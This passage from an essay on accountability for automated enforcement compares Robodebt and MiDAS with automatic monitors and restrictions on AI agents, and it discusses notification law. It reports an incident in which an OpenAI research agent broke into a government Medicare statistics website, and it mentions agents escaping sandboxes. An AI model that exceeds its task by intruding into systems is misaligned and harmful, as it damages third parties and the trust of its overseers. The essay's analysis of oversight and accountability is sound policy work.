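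The matching, the averaging and usually the debt itself were automatic, but people decided to start the scheme, to stop checking with employers and to carry on when the problems became known. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that such averaging might be unlawful. In *Royal commission blows lid on robodebt*, the member of parliament Andrew Wilkie (2023) recalls warning ministers and the Ombudsman as early as 2016. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against averaging. The scheme remained in place until 2019 despite numerous such rulings and several inquiries by oversight agencies, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

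The appeals helped the people who brought them but didn't change the rule. The department did not challenge the rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients couldn't rely on them. Officials also had a reason not to examine the rule too closely, because the government had budgeted for savings of well over a billion dollars. Outside checks were weak too, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the later inquiry also criticised the Ombudsman's office and the privacy regulator.

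The scheme ended after a recipient, Deanna Amato, sued the government in the Federal Court and the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. The government refunded about $750 million to some 380,000 people, and the settlement added $112 million in compensation, less than $300 each. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

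The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was inaccurate and unlawful. Its report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Holmes wrote in her preface that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became government policy, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

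### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud as well as to calculate what they owed. It introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, at a cost of $47 million. When employers' records didn't match a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system issued a finding of fraud. The claimant then owed the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone accused of receiving $3,000 too much owed $15,000 before interest. The state could take this from wages and tax refunds.

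Suppose a man earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits. MiDAS could spread his wages over the whole quarter, making it look as if he had earned $600 in every week he claimed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of the reversals up to then to this practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system also had a fault in importing data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed.

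Estimates of the error rate vary because they cover different cases.

| Cases | Findings of fraud that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Appeals | 92% |
| First state review, published in 2016 | 93% |
| Interim count of 14,454 cases, May 2017 | 47.5% |
| Completed review: 40,195 cases that software decided alone | 85% |
| Completed review: 22,589 cases in which staff took some part | 44% |

The 92 per cent figure, from Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), could overstate the problem, because innocent people are more likely to appeal. The 93 per cent figure is partial, because the review had covered only some of the 53,633 cases the system flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The completed review is the most informative. The error rate was about half as high when staff took part, although the two groups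 of cases may have differed in other ways. But 44 per cent of the findings were still wrong with staff involved, so their involvement was far from an adequate safeguard.

The agency had evidence of the errors, because it was losing most of its appeals. But many people didn't appeal in time because the agency had not properly told them about the accusation, which reduced the number of complaints that could have revealed the errors. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's auditor wanted people to get better explanations of why they were accused. The penalties also brought in money. According to IEEE Spectrum (2018), the agency's funds grew from around $3 million to over $69 million in little more than a year.

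The agency stopped making automatic findings of fraud in August 2015. When it finished its review two years later, it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017). Victims also sued for compensation in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that they had sued too late, but Michigan's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2019. The state then argued that they couldn't claim damages, which the court rejected in 2022 because the state had allegedly taken people's property without due process. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

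In an exchange with a reader in Communications of the ACM, Chandel lists fraud detection among the routine compliance decisions that suit automatic enforcement, unlike high-stakes decisions such as those in criminal justice. Michigan also treated fraud detection as routine, but its response, a large penalty that the state could take from people's wages, made the decisions high-stakes.

### Restricting people and restricting AI

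Robodebt and MiDAS acted directly against people, many of them poor. A restriction on an AI system first affects its developer and users, who usually have more money, better records and access to lawyers. It is therefore more reasonable to restrict the system first and hear objections afterwards.

It is fair to put the burden of proof on whoever has the evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts puts the burden on its staff, much as the Robodebt letters put it on welfare recipients. But OpenAI has the logs it needs to answer an alert, whereas the welfare recipients had to find old payslips.

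Restricting an agent can still harm people outside the company. An unpaid supplier may have to lay off staff, and it has no access to the agent's logs. A patient could be harmed if a hospital's ordering agent stops. Those affected need at least the protection that welfare claimants should have had, even though the restriction wasn't aimed at them.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible for what they could control and foresee. Nobody can foresee in detail what a learning machine will do, and its operator may be unable to control it, so when it causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. An automatic response could widen this gap, because nobody chooses the response at the time.

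Designers, deployers and the people who set thresholds make their choices before the system acts, and they can foresee the overall results even if they can't foresee each case. A manager who approves a monitor with a known false-alarm rate can estimate how many agents it will wrongly stop, though not which ones, and can arrange for someone to release them and pay for the damage. Robodebt's designers could have found the flaw in income averaging by working through a single example.

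This reply works well for the automatic response, which normally follows a fixed rule. It works less well for the behaviour of the AI system that the rule restricts, because developers often can't explain why a model did something. They can still be answerable for deploying the model without adequate safeguards.

When many people each contribute a small part of a rule, each can plausibly blame somebody else. The company can prevent this by naming one person in advance to answer for the whole rule.

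Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would be guilty if its AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor would not have to find an employee who intended the harm.

### The supervisor who takes the blame

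Naming the wrong person as responsible can make matters worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The software had not correctly identified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for times when Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver was at fault, but her job was to watch a machine that almost never needed intervention, which people do badly.

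A duty officer who can override automatic restrictions is in a similar position. On a busy shift, the officer may have only a few minutes for each alarm. If the officer frees an agent that then steals money, or leaves a hospital's agent switched off, the record will name the officer but probably won't mention that the company had refused to hire a second one. An officer should answer for an override only if they had the time, information and authority to decide properly. Otherwise, the person who set the workload should answer for it.

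### Whether a system can govern itself

A more radical objection is that automatic governance of this kind isn't governance at all. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that governance is invalid when it is reflexive, meaning that the party being governed also does the governing. Like refereeing a football match or issuing a driving licence, governance depends on a judgement by somebody else. Sawaf mainly targets safety measures that an AI company runs on its own systems and under its own authority, and proposes instead a separate layer that judges a system's conduct while it runs and whose decisions outsiders can inspect.

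Chandel replied to his critic that people write the rules and machines only apply them. Wei, in *AI Autonomous Governance*, similarly distinguishes carrying out a task from judging whether anyone should do it. Wei would let AI systems take on some management if their decisions were transparent, open to audit and intervention, and traceable to someone responsible. People would keep final authority over the whole arrangement.

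The reply rebuts the claim that the software governs itself. A lorry with a speed limiter doesn't regulate itself, because somebody else fitted the limiter and can adjust it. But the reply doesn't help if the rule restricts the same people who wrote it. OpenAI's framework had this weakness when the company applied it to Astra.

Sawaf goes too far in calling all such arrangements invalid. Self-government can be valid if somebody with a different interest can see the decision and contest it. Players of ultimate, a team sport with a flying disc, call their own fouls even at world championships, and this works because an opponent can dispute the call. The villagers and farmers in Ostrom's cases also policed themselves.

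Sawaf also proposes that a framework should pass only if it can handle every threat, from a misleading answer to an AI system acting on its own. A company's own trigger that stopped agents only when they escaped from sandboxes would fail this test, but it would still have been useful in June 2026.

### What European law covers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

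Recent cases have broadened the article. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The firm that calculates a number may therefore have legal duties even though another firm acts on it. In February 2025 the court held that a woman in Austria who had been refused a phone contract costing €10 a month was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

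A decision can still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR when a person is nominally involved. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts was automated because staff involvement was little more than symbolic.

Article 22 protects people, so neither an AI system nor the company that runs it can use it to challenge a restriction. It might help a self-employed person if a trigger suspends their own account. A supplier who goes unpaid because the company's agent is offline would have a weaker claim, since the decision was about the agent.

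Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it safely. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including this one, until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

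Article 14 requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but it doesn't give the developer a right to be told why software stopped it. Article 14 would apply to the monitor only if the monitor counted as high-risk. A developer restricted by another company has to rely on its contract with that company. If a public authority imposes the restriction, EU product law requires the authority to state its grounds. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency, it can act first but must hear the company soon afterwards.

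### An automatic duty to notify

Outsiders also can hold anyone to account only if they find out what happened. On 18 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read personal information.

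A rule requiring a company to notify the victim within 72 hours of learning about a breach would have removed only part of the delay.

| Stage | Actual delay | With a 72-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | 55 days | 55 days |
| Internal record to email, 10 September | 29 days | 3 days |
| Email to first reading by the health agency's security team | Almost 36 hours | Almost 36 hours |
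| Email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | 9 days |

The government would have received the email 26 days earlier. The longest delay would have stayed the same, because OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A duty that starts when a company becomes aware of a breach also gives the company a reason not to look for one. The law would therefore also have to require monitoring, or start the duty when a competent company should have noticed the breach.

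A trigger that sent a notice without a human check would have been faster but much less reliable. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 false notices. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's email went to an inbox that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. OpenAI told the government that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

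Some checking was reasonable, but 29 days was too long to wait before sending a first warning. OpenAI could have sent a short notice within three days and corrected it later. The warning's contents matter too. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing twelve days after the email.

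OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report the breach. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. In November the government announced a regulator and said it would make rapid notification compulsory, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports. But the recommendations the government accepted don't themselves create a duty or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

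Companies that report in time may get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This would encourage honest reports if the protection covers the reported incident but not a failure to fix its cause.

### Records and appeals

A record of an automatic response is useful if somebody who wasn't there can reconstruct what happened and knows whom to ask about it. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

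| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Divergence of 0.13 bits over 200 tool calls, threshold 0.085, with a copy of the calls |
| Rule version | Payment rule 14, approved by the finance director on 3 March |
| Action | Payment tools withdrawn at 14.05 on 30 June, with 12 payments held |
| Override | Tools restored at 16.20 by the duty officer, who found that quarter-end invoices had caused the change |
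| Named owner | The head of payments, who answers complaints and reviews the rule |

The copy of the calls lets a reviewer check the score, and the rule version lets the reviewer find every other case with the same fault. The list of held payments tells the company which suppliers to contact. Without that list, the company would probably compensate only the suppliers who complained. Nobody should be able to edit an entry, which is why the enforcement software in the Cournot experiment used a log that allowed only additions.

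The company should keep the record for as long as anyone can appeal. The AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but that can be too short, since Robodebt claimed debts from several years earlier. A supplier waiting for payment can do little with a log entry full of scores, so they also need a plain explanation and the name of someone who can reverse the decision.

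Appeals alone are a poor way to find a bad rule, because people who never receive a proper notice don't appeal. The company could have a person check 20 randomly chosen restrictions each month, and the rule would be suspended automatically if at least six were wrong. A rule with a 10 per cent error rate would fail this test in about one month in a hundred. At 44 per cent, the error rate in the MiDAS cases that involved staff, it would fail in 93 months out of a hundred. At 85 per cent, the error rate of the software alone, it would almost certainly fail in the first month, whereas MiDAS went on finding people guilty of fraud without human review for 22 months.
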